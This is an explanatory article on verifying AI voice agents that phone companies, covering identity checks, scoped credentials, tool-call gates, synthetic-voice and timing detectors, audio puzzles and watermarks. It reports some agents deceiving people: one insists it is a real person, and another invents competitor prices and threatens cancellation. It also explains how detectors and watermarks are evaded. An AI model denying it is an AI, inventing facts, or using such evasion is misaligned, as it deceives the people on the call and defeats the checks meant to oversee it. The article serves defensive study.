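# Verifying AI voice agents and limiting what they may do

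## AI voice agents on the phone and what must be checked about them

An AI voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation, usually over the telephone, and can take actions through other software during the conversation. Companies use voice agents to answer their phone lines in place of keypad menus, and to call customers and sales prospects. More recently, customers have begun to use their own agents to phone companies, to dispute a bill or wait on hold. A company that receives such a call has to determine who or what is calling and how much to let the caller do. If the company's own agent answers, the company has to limit that agent too, since callers will try to persuade it to do things the company never meant to allow.

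In an invented example, a customer thinks a $60 charge on a phone bill is wrong and has an AI agent call the telephone company to dispute it. The company's own voice agent answers. The customer's software is the calling agent, the company's software is the answering agent, and the customer is the calling agent's principal, the person it acts for. The answering agent can read accounts, issue credits and change the contact address on an account. Company policy lets it credit up to $25 alone and requires a member of staff to approve anything above that, so the two agents cannot settle the $60 dispute by themselves. The customer must also confirm any address change in the company's app before it is made. An address change moves no money, but whoever controls the contact address receives the bills, the security notices and quite possibly the password resets.

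### From sound to action

A phone call reaches the agent as a stream of digital audio. Many companies connect their phone lines to voice software through SIP (Session Initiation Protocol), the standard that sets up, transfers and ends calls over the internet. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent Builder*, a tool for making voice agents, supports SIP directly.

A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. This is harder on the phone because ordinary phone lines cut off the high frequencies that separate an "f" from an "s", and callers spend much of their time spelling names and reading out numbers. The software also has to detect when the caller has finished a sentence, since it will talk over people if it replies too soon and leave them in silence if it waits too long. Melamorsicata's *Dial Bot per Grok Bot* (2026) lists the default settings of one calling tool: the agent waits for a greeting before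 it speaks, stops when the other person interrupts, and plays faint office noise so that the line isn't silent like an automated switchboard.

A language model receives the text along with the company's written instructions and any reference documents the company has supplied. The model can produce words to speak and tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to carry out an action. In the example, a tool call might name the credit function, the account number and an amount of $20. The billing software, rather than the model, carries out or rejects the request, then returns a result that the model uses to compose its next sentence. A speech synthesiser turns that sentence into sound. CogniAgent, a vendor of such systems, describes its phone channel in its documentation as the same conversation as a text chat, with speech instead of typing.

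An agent's words may not match its actions. Only a tool call changes the account, so an answering agent may announce a credit that it never requested through a tool call, or issue one without mentioning it.

Each conversion between sound and text takes time and loses information, since a transcript usually omits hesitation and irritation. Speech-to-speech models avoid these conversions by using one model that takes in and produces sound. In June 2026, xAI added a guide to phone calls, covering keypad tones and call control, to its developer interface for voice agents, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (2026-06-27)* (2026), a tracker of the company's documentation. By August, the guide for its speech-to-speech interface also explained how the software reports whether a call transfer succeeded, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026).

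When speech recognition is a separate stage, a text of the caller's words exists before the model responds, and the company can log or filter it. With a speech-to-speech model, any transcript comes from a recogniser running alongside, and it can differ from what the model responded to. Both designs still make tool calls, because a billing system needs an account number and an amount in a fixed format, so a control placed at the tool call works for either.

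### Who calls whom

In the most familiar arrangement, the organisation's own agent answers the phone. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, moved phone support to such an agent in April 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX rolls out Grok AI voice assistant for Starlink customer support* (2026), it opens with "Hi there, I'm an AI assistant powered by Grok" and can troubleshoot faults and set up new accounts. The assistant in WebChatAgent's *AI Phone Agent & Voice Channel (Beta)* also greets the caller, always discloses that it is an AI, and answers from the company's documents. If the company has switched on the tools, it can book appointments, send requests to other systems or hand the call to a person. The company chooses every part of its agent but knows far less about the caller. Leena AI's *Phone call* explains that a phone call arrives over the public network with no logged-in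 session, so the software cannot establish who is calling until it asks.

When an organisation's AI agent makes the call, the person who answers has to check who is calling, usually without any tools for doing so. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", a "real estate assistant" phoning about property sales, was software. Asking whether the caller is human does not always help. In a recording released with AnswerConnect's *AI Customer Service Fail* (2026), an AI agent posing as a business representative keeps insisting that it is a real person. AnswerConnect sells human receptionists, so it has good reason to publicise the worst calls, but even one such call shows that a caller's denial is not proof that it is human.

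Customers may also have AI agents call businesses for them. Google demonstrated this in 2018 with Duplex, which phoned restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings (Yeni Asır, *Yapay zeka telefonları sizin için cevaplayacak*, 2026). Little followed for years. In early 2026, JB Bednar of TTEC, a firm that runs call centres for other companies, described AI agents phoning TTEC's health-care clients to confirm a patient's benefits or obtain approval for a procedure (1to1 Media, *AI is calling. How do you answer?*). By about the start of October, such calls were still a small share of the total but growing fast, according to newmoney's *Η νέα πραγματικότητα στην εξυπηρέτηση πελατών*, a Greek retelling of reporting by Business Insider. Much of the AI traffic that TTEC handled was between businesses, such as a small medical practice using an agent instead of a secretary to phone an insurer, and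 agents sent by individual consumers were rarer.

### Grok Bot starts making calls

That picture predates the calling feature of Grok Bot, xAI's assistant for paying subscribers, which carries out tasks from its own computer in the cloud. Musk announced on 25 October 2026 that it could phone a person or a business, make a request, take notes and send back a summary. Tesla Mag's *Grok va passer vos coups de fil à votre place* (2026) pointed out that he had not said when calls would begin or whether the bot had to disclose that it was an AI. The feature became generally available on 3 November, for US numbers only.

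Teslarati's *Elon Musk's Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026) collected some of the first calls. Peter Yang's bot phoned Comcast, worked through the menu, turned down three upsells, cited a competitor's price and cut the bill from $84 to $45 a month. The call took about 25 minutes, and the bot paused for Yang's approval before accepting the final terms. When a company asks for information the bot doesn't have, a box opens in the user's chat, and the bot speaks the answer the user types. Another user reported that a representative refused to cancel a subscription after realizing an AI was calling. Users chose which calls to post, so these examples probably make the feature look better than it is. By late October, Grok Bot had more than 600,000 daily users, according to company figures, and ordinary subscribers could have it call a company for them without building anything. It is unclear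 how many do.

EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (2026) reported that by 4 December the user had to approve each call before it started, and could follow a live transcript, join the call or hang up. Cursor, a coding-tool company, also includes the bot in its plans. Under its *Grok Bot Terms*, every call includes an announcement that it comes from a virtual assistant on the customer's behalf, and the customer may not turn the announcement off. The terms forbid impersonation and marketing calls. They also make the customer the "caller of record", solely responsible for complying with the laws on robocalls, caller ID and recording. The customer remains responsible even when using the approval controls, which the terms offer "as aids only".

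In November, companies that Grok Bot called saw a temporary number on their screens, as PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) noted. On 4 December, Grok Bot's account on X announced that the bot could call from the user's own number. ETV Bharat's *Grok Bot Receives New Features* (2026) reproduces the post, and EconoTimes specifies that the user must have verified the number.

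TTEC's systems had been flagging AI callers partly because they rang from a number that was not on the customer's file. An agent calling from the customer's own number will not trigger that flag. Parloa's *Call center identity verification* (2026), a July guide from a company that sells answering agents, recommends skipping identity questions when the incoming number matches the customer's record, and adding stronger checks only for risky requests or suspicious signals. A telephone company following that advice would have questioned the customer's agent in November and let it straight through to the account in December, even if the customer's permission had not changed.

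### Four separate questions

An incoming call from an agent leaves the company with four things to find out:

1. Is the caller a machine?
2. Who operates it?
3. Whom does it act for?
4. What may it do now?

It is tempting to treat an answer to one of these as progress on the others. Mostly it isn't.

If the calling agent in the example announces that it is a virtual assistant, or the company's software picks up signs of synthetic speech, the company has good reason to think it is dealing with a machine but still has little basis for deciding whether to help. Call-centre staff in newmoney's account had met a law firm's agent that phones a Californian insurer several times a shift to collect details of accident claims. Another agent asked a credit-card company's employee how it might reach a representative like her, which she took for an attempt to map the phone system. Some companies block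 such callers, and Bednar thinks the volume of calls is one reason. Biometric Update's *The agentic caller always rings at scale*, relaying an article by Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting fake voices, warns that a company that cracks down on agents risks turning away real customers' requests.

It can be hard to say who operates a voice agent. Dial Bot, the calling tool that Melamorsicata described in September, is an add-on for Grok Bot. Matt Palmer wrote it, Bland AI dials the number and runs the conversation, and the user supplies the instructions. With Grok Bot's own calling feature, the terms make the user legally responsible, while the provider can block numbers, limit calls and cut off access. A relying party, meaning the organisation that must decide whether to trust a caller's claims, would like to reach one operator that can both answer for the calls and stop them,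 but here the user answers for them and the provider can stop them. Signed caller ID, with which phone companies vouch for a caller's right to a number, helps with part of this. But even if the phone company could prove that a call came from Grok Bot, the customer could be any of several hundred thousand people.

Even after a company confirms that its own customer sent an agent, it must still learn what the customer asked for. *I made a voice agent to call my internet provider* (Business Insider, 2025) describes an agent that a reporter built to get a lower internet bill. The agent invented lower competitor prices, repeatedly threatened to cancel the service and then asked for a transfer to someone who could get the job done. The reporter ended the call early, afraid that the agent would cancel a connection the reporter needed. The principal was legitimate, but nobody had spelled out the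 delegation, the grant of limited authority from a principal to an agent, to either the agent or the company. Stošić (2026), in *When AI agents act on behalf of customers*, argues that a service organisation has to understand the authority behind a request as well as the request, including which decisions still need the customer.

The company's own rules also limit what an agent may do. At the credit-card company in newmoney's report, only the cardholder can cancel a card, and must be on the line to do it, so even an honest agent with the customer's permission cannot. An agent's authority at any moment depends on what its principal has granted, what the relying party permits, and whether either has since changed those permissions. Some requests need almost no checking. The telephone company can tell any caller its opening hours, and a restaurant booking, in Bednar's comparison, carries less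 risk than a transfer between bank accounts.

Authentication is checking that a caller or agent is who or what it claims to be, and authorisation is deciding what an authenticated party may do. Call centres have spent decades on authentication and have tended to let authorisation follow from it, so a caller who is authenticated as the customer may do whatever the customer may do. This is reasonable when the caller and the customer are the same person.

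### What the old checks prove when an agent takes them

About 65% of contact-centre calls include authentication, according to a 2024 industry count that Parloa cites. Companies designed the usual checks for human callers, and each relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for AI agents.

Security questions rely on only the customer knowing the answer. Data breaches had weakened that assumption long before AI callers arrived, because stolen personal data is cheap. When an agent answers correctly, the company learns only that the agent has the data, which may have come from the customer or a thief. In Grok Bot's case, the customer may even be typing the answer during the call. That would be decent evidence of consent if the company could see it, but the company hears only the bot's voice.

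Vendors disagree about whether AI agents can pass security questions. Parloa says legitimate AI callers cannot use them. Reality Defender, according to Biometric Update, says AI callers answer them accurately and call from numbers that pass the phone companies' checks. In Bednar's experience at TTEC, AI agents often lack the information they need. The most likely explanation is that the result depends on what information the customer gave the agent. Business Insider's reporter gave the agent the account details beforehand, and the representative showed no sign of suspicion in a five-minute call. If that explanation is right, security questions perversely favor agents whose customers give away every secret over agents whose customers are careful.

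A voiceprint is a stored mathematical summary of a customer's voice, which software compares with the voice on the line. The check assumes that the customer is speaking live. An agent using a stock voice will fail it even with the customer's full permission, while an agent using a copy of the customer's voice may pass. Business Insider's reporter spent an hour making such a copy from a radio interview and programming in the account details, and by September 2026 Dial Bot offered users a replica of their own voice from ten seconds of audio. The reporter's clone spoke to a human representative, not a voiceprint system, so the experiment does not measure how often clones defeat the software. Still, a match now shows at most that somebody had a recording of the customer. A clone that passes can also do harm by hiding from the company that it is talking to a machine.

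One-time codes are the most reliable check. The company sends a short-lived code to the customer's registered phone, and the caller reads it back, which shows that the caller has access to that phone at that moment. Agents already ask their users for such codes. In the set-up that Bland's *Grok Bot* documents, the bot opens and pays for an account with Bland's calling service, and the user's only manual step is to relay a texted code. If the calling agent in the example reads back a code from the telephone company, somebody with access to the customer's phone has just passed it on. That is evidence of the customer's involvement, unless the agent can read the customer's messages without asking. But the code doesn't show what the customer agreed to. If a customer relays a code to have a $60 charge reviewed, the company's system also takes it as approval of whatever the agent asks next, including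 a new contact address. Fraudsters exploited this weakness well before AI by phoning people and persuading them to read codes aloud.

### Credentials, scopes and gates

All three checks can at best connect a call to a customer, and none of them limits what the caller may do. To set that limit, a company needs a credential with a restricted scope. A credential is data that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password or a signed token, which is a small piece of data that the receiving system can check for tampering. Its scope is the list of actions and data that it covers. A hotel key card is similar. It opens only one room and the front door, and only until checkout, so the hotel does not have to trust the guest to stay out of the other rooms. The customer in the example could in principle give the calling agent a credential that only lets it view and dispute the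 $60 charge. An agent with that credential could not change the address, even if it misunderstood its instructions or a third party took it over.

The company also has to limit what its own agent can do, and written instructions do this badly. If the company writes "never credit more than $25" into the answering agent's instructions, the model receives that rule as text along with everything the caller says, and a persuasive or dishonest caller may still get it to request a larger credit. A gate is a check outside the model that allows, refuses or holds a tool call before it takes effect. It compares the amount requested with the policy limit, and the caller's words play no part in the comparison. If the agent requests a $60 credit, the gate holds the request until a staff member approves it, which is called an approval step. The gate also holds any address change until the customer confirms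 it in the app, even if the caller has passed every identity check the company has.

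## Telling from the call itself whether the caller is a machine

The telephone company's gates work the same way whether a person or a program is calling, but the company still has reasons to find out which it is. A voiceprint match means little if software is speaking, and a manager who sees calls getting longer would want to know whether customers or their agents are the cause. Spoken announcements and watermarks (inaudible signals that some speech generators add to their output) help only when the caller's software supplies them. Otherwise the company has to judge from the call itself, using the sound of the voice, the timing of the words, and the caller's response to a test.

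Software turns such evidence into a score, and the company picks a threshold above which it treats a caller as a machine. A lower threshold catches more machines but also flags more people. Researchers summarize this trade-off with two figures. ROC-AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of machines caught against the share of people wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine scores higher than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of machines the software misses equals the share of people it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

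### The sound of the voice

Speech generators leave traces in their audio. For example, the resonances of the mouth and throat may vary too little, or the upper frequencies may contain a faint pattern from the software that builds the sound wave. An audio deepfake detector is a program, usually a neural network, that learns to recognize these traces from thousands of labelled recordings of real and synthetic speech. Detectors do well on older recordings. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a comparison of detection tools, all six detectors tested on a sample of ASVspoof 2019, the standard benchmark of its day, scored above 0.978 ROC-AUC.

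A phone line removes much of what these detectors rely on. An ordinary line samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it cannot carry anything above 4 kHz. A codec, the software that compresses the call, then discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, which often includes the traces of synthesis.

Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, trained a neural detector, AASIST, on clean recordings and then tested it on seven kinds of channel. Its equal error rate was 1.73% on the 2019 benchmark, 23.7% on uncompressed fakes from generators it had not met in training, and 46.7% when those fakes had crossed the telephone network. The network's narrow frequency range was not the main cause of that last increase. G.711, the simple codec of traditional phone lines, halves the range but left the error at about 24%, while Opus, an internet codec that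 keeps the full range, raised it to 36.8%. A simpler detector built on 36 hand-chosen measurements was more sensitive to the narrow range. Its error was 18% on uncompressed speech, 21% or less on channels that kept the full range, and between 24% and 31% on every narrow one. A company therefore can't tell from the type of phone line how badly a given detector will do on it.

Four of the 36 measurements stayed reliable on every channel. All four describe the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which lies well inside the frequency range that a phone line carries. Real speakers in the data had a higher and more variable first formant than synthetic ones. A detector that used only these four measurements had a steady but high error of 21.6%, both on uncompressed speech and over the telephone network. When Sukhdeve and colleagues added phone codecs to the training data of the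 36-measurement detector, its error varied by only about 2 points between channels, compared with 13 before.

New speech generators cause detectors as much trouble as bad phone lines do. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) ran eight published detectors, without retraining, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent systems. The best had an equal error rate of 28.98%, and five did about as well as guessing or worse. No detector got below 41% on Seed-VC, a program that converts one person's voice into another's. Reducing the audio to the telephone sampling rate raised the best detector's error rate only from 26.7% to 29.5%, but MP3 compression raised it to 48.4%. Adding white noise lowered it to 17.4%. This may be an artifact, because the benchmark contains processed copies of the fakes but only original recordings of real people, so a detector could have separated noisy clips from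 clean ones. That makes the compression results more worrying, because the real speech was undamaged.

Detectors also do worse on fakes from outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available audio detectors on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024. The detectors' ROC-AUC was on average 48% lower than on academic data, and many performed close to chance.

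Larger detectors do much better on at least some of this material. On In-the-Wild, a collection of publicly circulated fakes, the AASIST detector that Sukhdeve and colleagues trained had an error of 37.6%, while a much larger model in *DetectZoo*, first trained on large amounts of speech, had an error of 1.20%. However, those recordings are not phone calls and include no fakes from 2026 generators. The most likely explanation for the conflicting numbers is that a detector works when its training covered generators and channels similar to those it encounters, and that its score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of this.

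Reality Defender claims that its acoustic analysis works across the full range of synthesis techniques, according to Biometric Update. Biometric Update also reports a warning from the research firm Gartner that buyers have no way to check or compare such claims. A telephone company can, however, test a product itself by running it on recordings of its own calls.

Real voices can also sound synthetic, for instance after passing through a neural codec, which sends a short string of codes and uses a neural network to rebuild the voice at the other end. Many speech generators use the same rebuilding stage. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) covers seven such codecs and reports that they degrade detection more severely than conventional compression does. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026)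 found that two of them, at low data rates, mainly made genuine speech harder to recognize as genuine. Traditional phone lines don't use neural codecs, but a customer who calls through an internet app that does could set off the detector with a real voice.

### The timing of the words

Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026), in *FEND*, tested whether a voice agent could use sound and timing to recognise, during a live call, what had picked up. They work at Observe.AI, whose voice agents phone people, and they hand-labelled 1,000 of its calls, chosen at random. A live person had answered 48.1% of them, voicemail or an answering machine 44.6%, an AI 6.9% and a keypad menu 0.4%. The AIs were call screeners, which answer calls from unknown numbers on somebody's phone, ask who is calling and why, and decide whether to pass the call on.

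Simple measurements of sound did badly at telling machines from people. The team chose five, such as the flatness of the background noise and the average length of an unbroken stretch of speech. They first compared two collections of human speech, reasoning that a measurement that separates one set of people from another must be picking up the recording conditions. Four of the five failed this check. The fifth, the length of unbroken speech, separated synthetic from human speech at 0.624 ROC-AUC, but it caught no synthetic speech when the threshold was set to flag about 1% of people. The experiment shows the weakness of simple measurements more than of sound in general, because a trained neural detector might have done better and the synthetic clips were read from prompts, not taken from live calls.

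Timing did much better. The speech recogniser that an agent already uses reports when each word starts and ends. From the other party's first turn, the software computes seven numbers, four for the gaps between words, two for word lengths and one for speaking speed. People pause to breathe and think, while a synthetic voice tends to speak a sentence without pausing. A simple statistical model using these numbers reached 0.952 ROC-AUC, so it would rate a random AI as more likely to be a machine than a random person about 95 times in 100. With a threshold set to flag 5% of people, it caught 77.4% of the AIs, typically flagging a call about two seconds after it was answered.

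Compression does little damage to this evidence, because a codec changes the frequencies within a word but barely changes when the word begins. Noise and dropouts on a bad line may still cause the recogniser to misplace word boundaries. Kumar and colleagues have not repeated the result with a different recogniser.

The complete system, called FEND, also listens for the beep of an answering machine, checks for stock phrases such as "after the tone", and uses a language model to look for voicemail and menus in the transcript. It assumes the other party is a person unless one of these detectors fires, and decides within 20 seconds. On the half of the calls held back for testing, it labelled 7 of 241 live people (2.9%) as automated. It identified only 16 of 35 AIs (45.7%) correctly and took 18 of the others for voicemail, partly because voicemail evidence takes priority when its detectors disagree.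 The 77.4% therefore applies to the timing model alone. With its standard settings, the answering-machine detector in Asterisk, a widely used open-source phone system, labelled 65.8% of the live people in a public set of clips as machines, and 29.8% after the team tuned it. It treats a short "Hello?" as the sign of a person and a longer greeting as the sign of a recording.

The timing result rests on few calls. The sample contained 69 AI answerers, all screeners and apparently all from one product, so the model may have learned the rhythm of that product. The team could score only 62 of the 481 people, because the rest said fewer than four words in their first turn. The calls were also all outbound, whereas the telephone company in the example receives the call. A customer's agent disputing a charge may speak quite differently from a screener asking for a name. A person who phones about a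 bill usually opens with a sentence or two, which gives the software more to measure but also exposes more people to a false alarm. An operator who wants to avoid detection can easily insert pauses, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

### What listeners can tell unaided

People often misjudge by ear whether a voice is real or fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports on an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on real clips and on fakes from 138 systems. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but their accuracy on real voices had dropped from 72.7% to 64.1%. They had become more suspicious of all voices, and called real ones fake more than a third of the time. Fakes from commercial services, which a business or a fraudster can most easily buy, were the hardest to identify, at 61.3%. Practice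 helped a little. Players scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after fifteen, but the game showed them the right answer after every clip, and call-centre staff seldom get that feedback.

Other experiments give similar or worse results. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) summarises work by Barrington and colleagues in which people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, and accepted a clone as the same speaker about 80% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 22 listeners heard the opening lines of scam calls, with "um" and short pauses written into the scripts for both human and synthetic voices. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them mistook six of the eight synthetic clips for people and five of the eight human clips for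 AI. They said they had relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the synthetic voices also had. With so few listeners and only two human speakers, the exact percentage means little, but reliance on cues that any script can supply is a believable explanation for the errors.

A live conversation offers more clues than a clip. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people who had talked with AI agents on video were asked how long it took them to realise this, and 80.5% said they knew within ten seconds. However, the question itself revealed that the agents were AI, and many of the clues were visual. Some clues would carry over to the phone, such as the tone of the voice and the delay before a reply. The Brisbane radio host who needed several minutes to recognise "Daniel" as an AI had only clues of this kind. Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues also argue in *PITCH* (2024) that years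 of dropped words and poor sound on phone calls have taught people to make allowances for distorted speech.

### Giving the caller a test

A company can ask the caller to do something that is easy for people but hard for machines. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur et al., 2023) proposes that, on suspicious calls, the caller be asked to make a sound that voice-cloning software would badly distort, making the fake easier for a detector or the person on the call to notice.

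Mittal and colleagues recorded 100 people doing 20 such tasks, including whispering, cupping a hand over the mouth, clapping, singing and speaking over music. They then converted the recordings into other people's voices, which produced 1.6 million fakes. Software scored each recording on whether the speaker had done the task, how many words remained intelligible and how natural the speech sounded. This score separated real from fake with a ROC-AUC of 0.56 on ordinary speech, an average of 0.887 on the ten best tasks, and 0.97 on cupping the mouth. Clapping and coughing were nearly useless. On a harder set of recordings, human judges were right 72.6% of the time alone and 79.4% when they could see the software's result.

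Such tasks go out of date. Six of the nine that Yasur's team had tested no longer worked against the newer voice converter that Mittal and colleagues used, and that converter is now more than two years old. Mittal's team also used recordings with twice the sampling rate of a phone line. On a real call, the codec would distort the genuine whisper as well as the fake one, and the phone's noise suppression may remove the clap or the music before anyone hears it. More important for the telephone company, the experiment tested a human fraudster using voice-changing software. It left out programs that generate speech from text, because those available at the time could not reproduce emotion and similar nuances. Nobody in the experiment asked an autonomous agent to whisper, so the 0.887 does not measure how often one would fail.

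Another option is to give the caller a puzzle. Websites have long offered audio CAPTCHAs to people who cannot see the picture version, asking them to type digits heard through noise or to count sounds. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested seven of these, including one for telephones, and the results barely separated people from machines. AI models that take in sound directly solved about 42%, speech recognition combined with a language model solved about 50%, and people passed 61.9% on the first try.

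Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Being Wrong Is Right*, found that the strongest attacks on nine older test designs succeeded between 45% and 100% of the time. They built a test that plays sounds people reliably mishear and accepts the typical human mistake as the correct answer. In one task, the recording contains more sounds than people notice, and a caller who reports the true number fails. This task and a second one together let through at most 3% of attempts by seven AI models, even when the attacker explained the trick to the model or had it imitate a human listener. The two tasks together let through 76% of people, who took about 82 seconds.

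That is a big improvement on the older puzzles, but a quarter of the people still failed, and all 50 were adult native English speakers listening online. The illusions depend on exact properties of the sound, which a phone codec alters, and Bao's team didn't test them over the phone. They also didn't test a model that an attacker had trained on human answers. An attacker could presumably collect those answers, since the designers have to collect them to build the test.

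A test can also let an agent prove that it is a machine. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes a website puzzle based on a text of several hundred words, which eight language models answered in a median of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) also relies on people being unable to read fast enough to finish in time. This does not work in speech, because reading the typical 820-word text aloud would take more than five minutes. The company would have to send the text over a data connection, and the test would identify only cooperative agents, since an agent that wants to pass for a person would fail on purpose.

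### How many flags are right

Suppose the telephone company ignores the doubts about transferring FEND's results and runs the timing model on its incoming calls, where it catches 77.4% of AIs and flags 5% of people. If 6.9% of callers are AIs, then 1,000 calls contain 69 AIs and 931 people. The software flags 53 of the AIs (0.774 × 69) and 47 of the people (0.05 × 931). Only 53 of the 100 flagged callers are machines. The result depends heavily on how common AI callers are:

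| Share of callers that are AIs | AIs flagged per 1,000 calls | People flagged per 1,000 calls | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 6.9% | 53 | 47 | 53% |
| 20% | 155 | 40 | 79% |

The 6.9% is the share of AIs among those who answered Observe.AI's calls, and a company that receives calls may see far fewer. At TTEC in the autumn, AIs were a small part of the total. If AIs made up 1% of callers, six out of seven flagged callers would be people. For nine in ten flags to be correct at that share, with the same detection rate, the software would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand human callers. Nobody has shown that software can do this on phone calls, and showing it would take many thousands of recordings of real people.

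Following up with a test helps less than one might expect. If 1% of callers were AIs and the company gave Bao's combined puzzle to everyone, only about 4% of those who failed would be machines. If it gave the puzzle only to callers whom the timing model had flagged, and the two methods made their mistakes independently, it would refuse about 12 people and 7 or 8 machines in every 1,000 calls. The other 38 flagged people would spend more than a minute on the listening puzzle before getting through.

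### Who gets flagged by mistake

King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, calls it a fundamental difficulty that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. These errors probably don't fall evenly. Kumar and colleagues identify people with strong accents or poor phone lines as the most likely to be misread, but they could not say how the error varies between groups, and they think this must be measured before callers are treated differently by class. Tests can also exclude people, since a customer with hearing loss may fail a puzzle designed for typical hearing. Human judges found that speakers in Mittal's recordings had performed the task only about 86% of the time. Those speakers were paid volunteers reading instructions on a screen, so an annoyed customer on a bus would presumably do worse.

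People who speak through a synthetic voice face the most certain harm. Some people with motor neurone disease, which can take away the ability to speak, use a device that speaks the words they type. When one of them phones about the $60 charge, a sound detector may correctly find that the voice is synthetic and still be wrong about the caller. The timing model will probably misjudge the caller too, since the device speaks each typed sentence without pausing for breath. Nor can the customer pass a test that asks for a whisper or a hand cupped over the mouth. Because every method that examines the voice fails for these callers, a second check doesn't catch the first one's mistake, and the independence assumed in the calculation above is false for them. A puzzle that accepts a typed answer would be fairer, provided that the person can hear it and type quickly enough.

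The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does with the flag. If it hangs up, it cuts off a disabled customer, possibly on every call. If the answering agent only asks, "Are you calling for yourself or for someone else?", a human caller loses a few seconds. Because so many flags are wrong, only mild responses like this question are defensible. The company can also use the scores without acting on individual calls, for instance to estimate whether the share of AI callers is rising, as long as it corrects for false alarms.

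### What a correct flag leaves open

Even if the software correctly identifies the caller in the example as an AI, the caller could be the customer's agent or a fraudster's. Both can run on the same service, with the same stock voice and rhythm, and any traces the detector picks up come from the speech generator they share. If one AI caller in fifty is fraudulent, and the software flags honest and dishonest agents equally often, one in fifty of the flagged agents is fraudulent too.

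Callers flagged as AI may be more honest than AI callers as a whole, because fraudsters have a reason to vary the pauses, add background noise or switch to a new generator, while ordinary customers who ask an assistant to dispute a bill don't. Spoken announcements don't separate the two groups either, since Grok Bot makes the same announcement for an honest customer as for a thief who uses it to phone about somebody else's account.

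A verdict of "human" is no safer. The fraudster in Mittal's experiment was a person who spoke live through a voice converter. On such a call, a good sound detector should find a synthetic voice, but the timing should seem human because it comes from a real speaker. A company that relied on timing would therefore accept the impostor. Relying on sound should stop the impostor, but would block legitimate customers who disguise their voices for privacy too. The caller could also be a thief who uses their own voice and has the customer's details.

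## Requiring AI callers to identify themselves

A company wouldn't have to guess whether a caller is a machine if the caller's software identified itself. The software could do this aloud, or its speech generator could add a watermark that other software can detect. Several laws and platform rules now require one or the other. Most were written for companies that phone consumers, so working out what they require of a customer's agent that phones a company takes careful reading.

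### Saying it aloud

A spoken statement works on any phone line, and both a call-centre employee and an answering agent's speech recogniser can understand it. But if a developer only adds "say that you are an AI" to the model's instructions, the model may leave the statement out or contradict it later, as the agent in AnswerConnect's recording did when it insisted it was a real person. It is safer to have the calling software play a fixed announcement before the model can speak.

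Platforms can require disclosure from everyone who builds on them. Google promised built-in disclosure in 2018, after critics objected that the people in its Duplex demonstration did not know they were talking to software. OpenAI opened a speech-to-speech interface to developers in 2024, and its policies require them to make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious from context. Grok Bot's terms are stricter because they do not let the user turn off the announcement. Platform rules also cover hobbyists whom regulators are unlikely to notice, but a platform can drop its rules whenever it wants.

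An announcement at the start of a call also reaches only the people on the line at that point. If the telephone company transfers the calling agent to the billing department, the new employee won't have heard the announcement, so the agent has to repeat it after every transfer.

### Watermarks in the sound

AudioSeal, an audio watermarking system that San Roman and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, consists of two neural networks trained together. The first takes a clip of speech and produces a very quiet waveform of the same length, which the software adds to the clip. Training penalises any addition that a listener might notice, so the network learns to hide the signal beneath louder sounds close to it in time and pitch. The second network, the detector, scores every sample of the audio, 16,000 a second, for the mark, so it can pick out one synthetic sentence in the middle of a human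 conversation. During training, the software damages the marked audio with noise, filtering and compression before passing it to the detector, so the first network learns to make marks that are more likely to survive such damage.

The mark can also carry a 16-bit message. Its 65,536 possible values are enough to identify a speech generator but far too few to describe what a customer has authorised.

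A watermark detector looks for a pattern that ordinary speech does not contain, so it can raise far fewer false alarms than software that judges how natural a voice sounds. Missed watermarks are the bigger problem. Wen and colleagues (2025) reproduced nine watermarking schemes and tested them against 22 types of attack in 109 settings, including signal processing, re-recording and AI tools that regenerate the sound. No scheme withstood every attack. O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) removed leading speech watermarks with little loss of quality and without knowing how the schemes worked. They blame the basic design, which adds a faint signal to finished speech, because any process that rebuilds the speech can discard that signal.

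A phone call does some of this damage to a watermark even when nobody is attacking it. The line cuts off any part of the mark above 4 kHz, and the codec tends to discard the quiet detail that hides the rest. A designer could train a watermarking scheme for phone codecs, but a company should test it on its own lines before relying on it.

Deliberate removal is harder to prevent. San Roman's team found that an attacker who has the detector can use it to erase the watermark, and recommended keeping the detector secret. Thousands of companies would need a detector to check their incoming calls, so it would not stay secret for long. Companies could instead send audio to the watermark's owner for checking, but that would mean sharing their customers' calls with another firm. A company can therefore learn almost nothing about a caller from a missing watermark, though finding one is good evidence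 of synthetic speech.

### What US telephone law requires today

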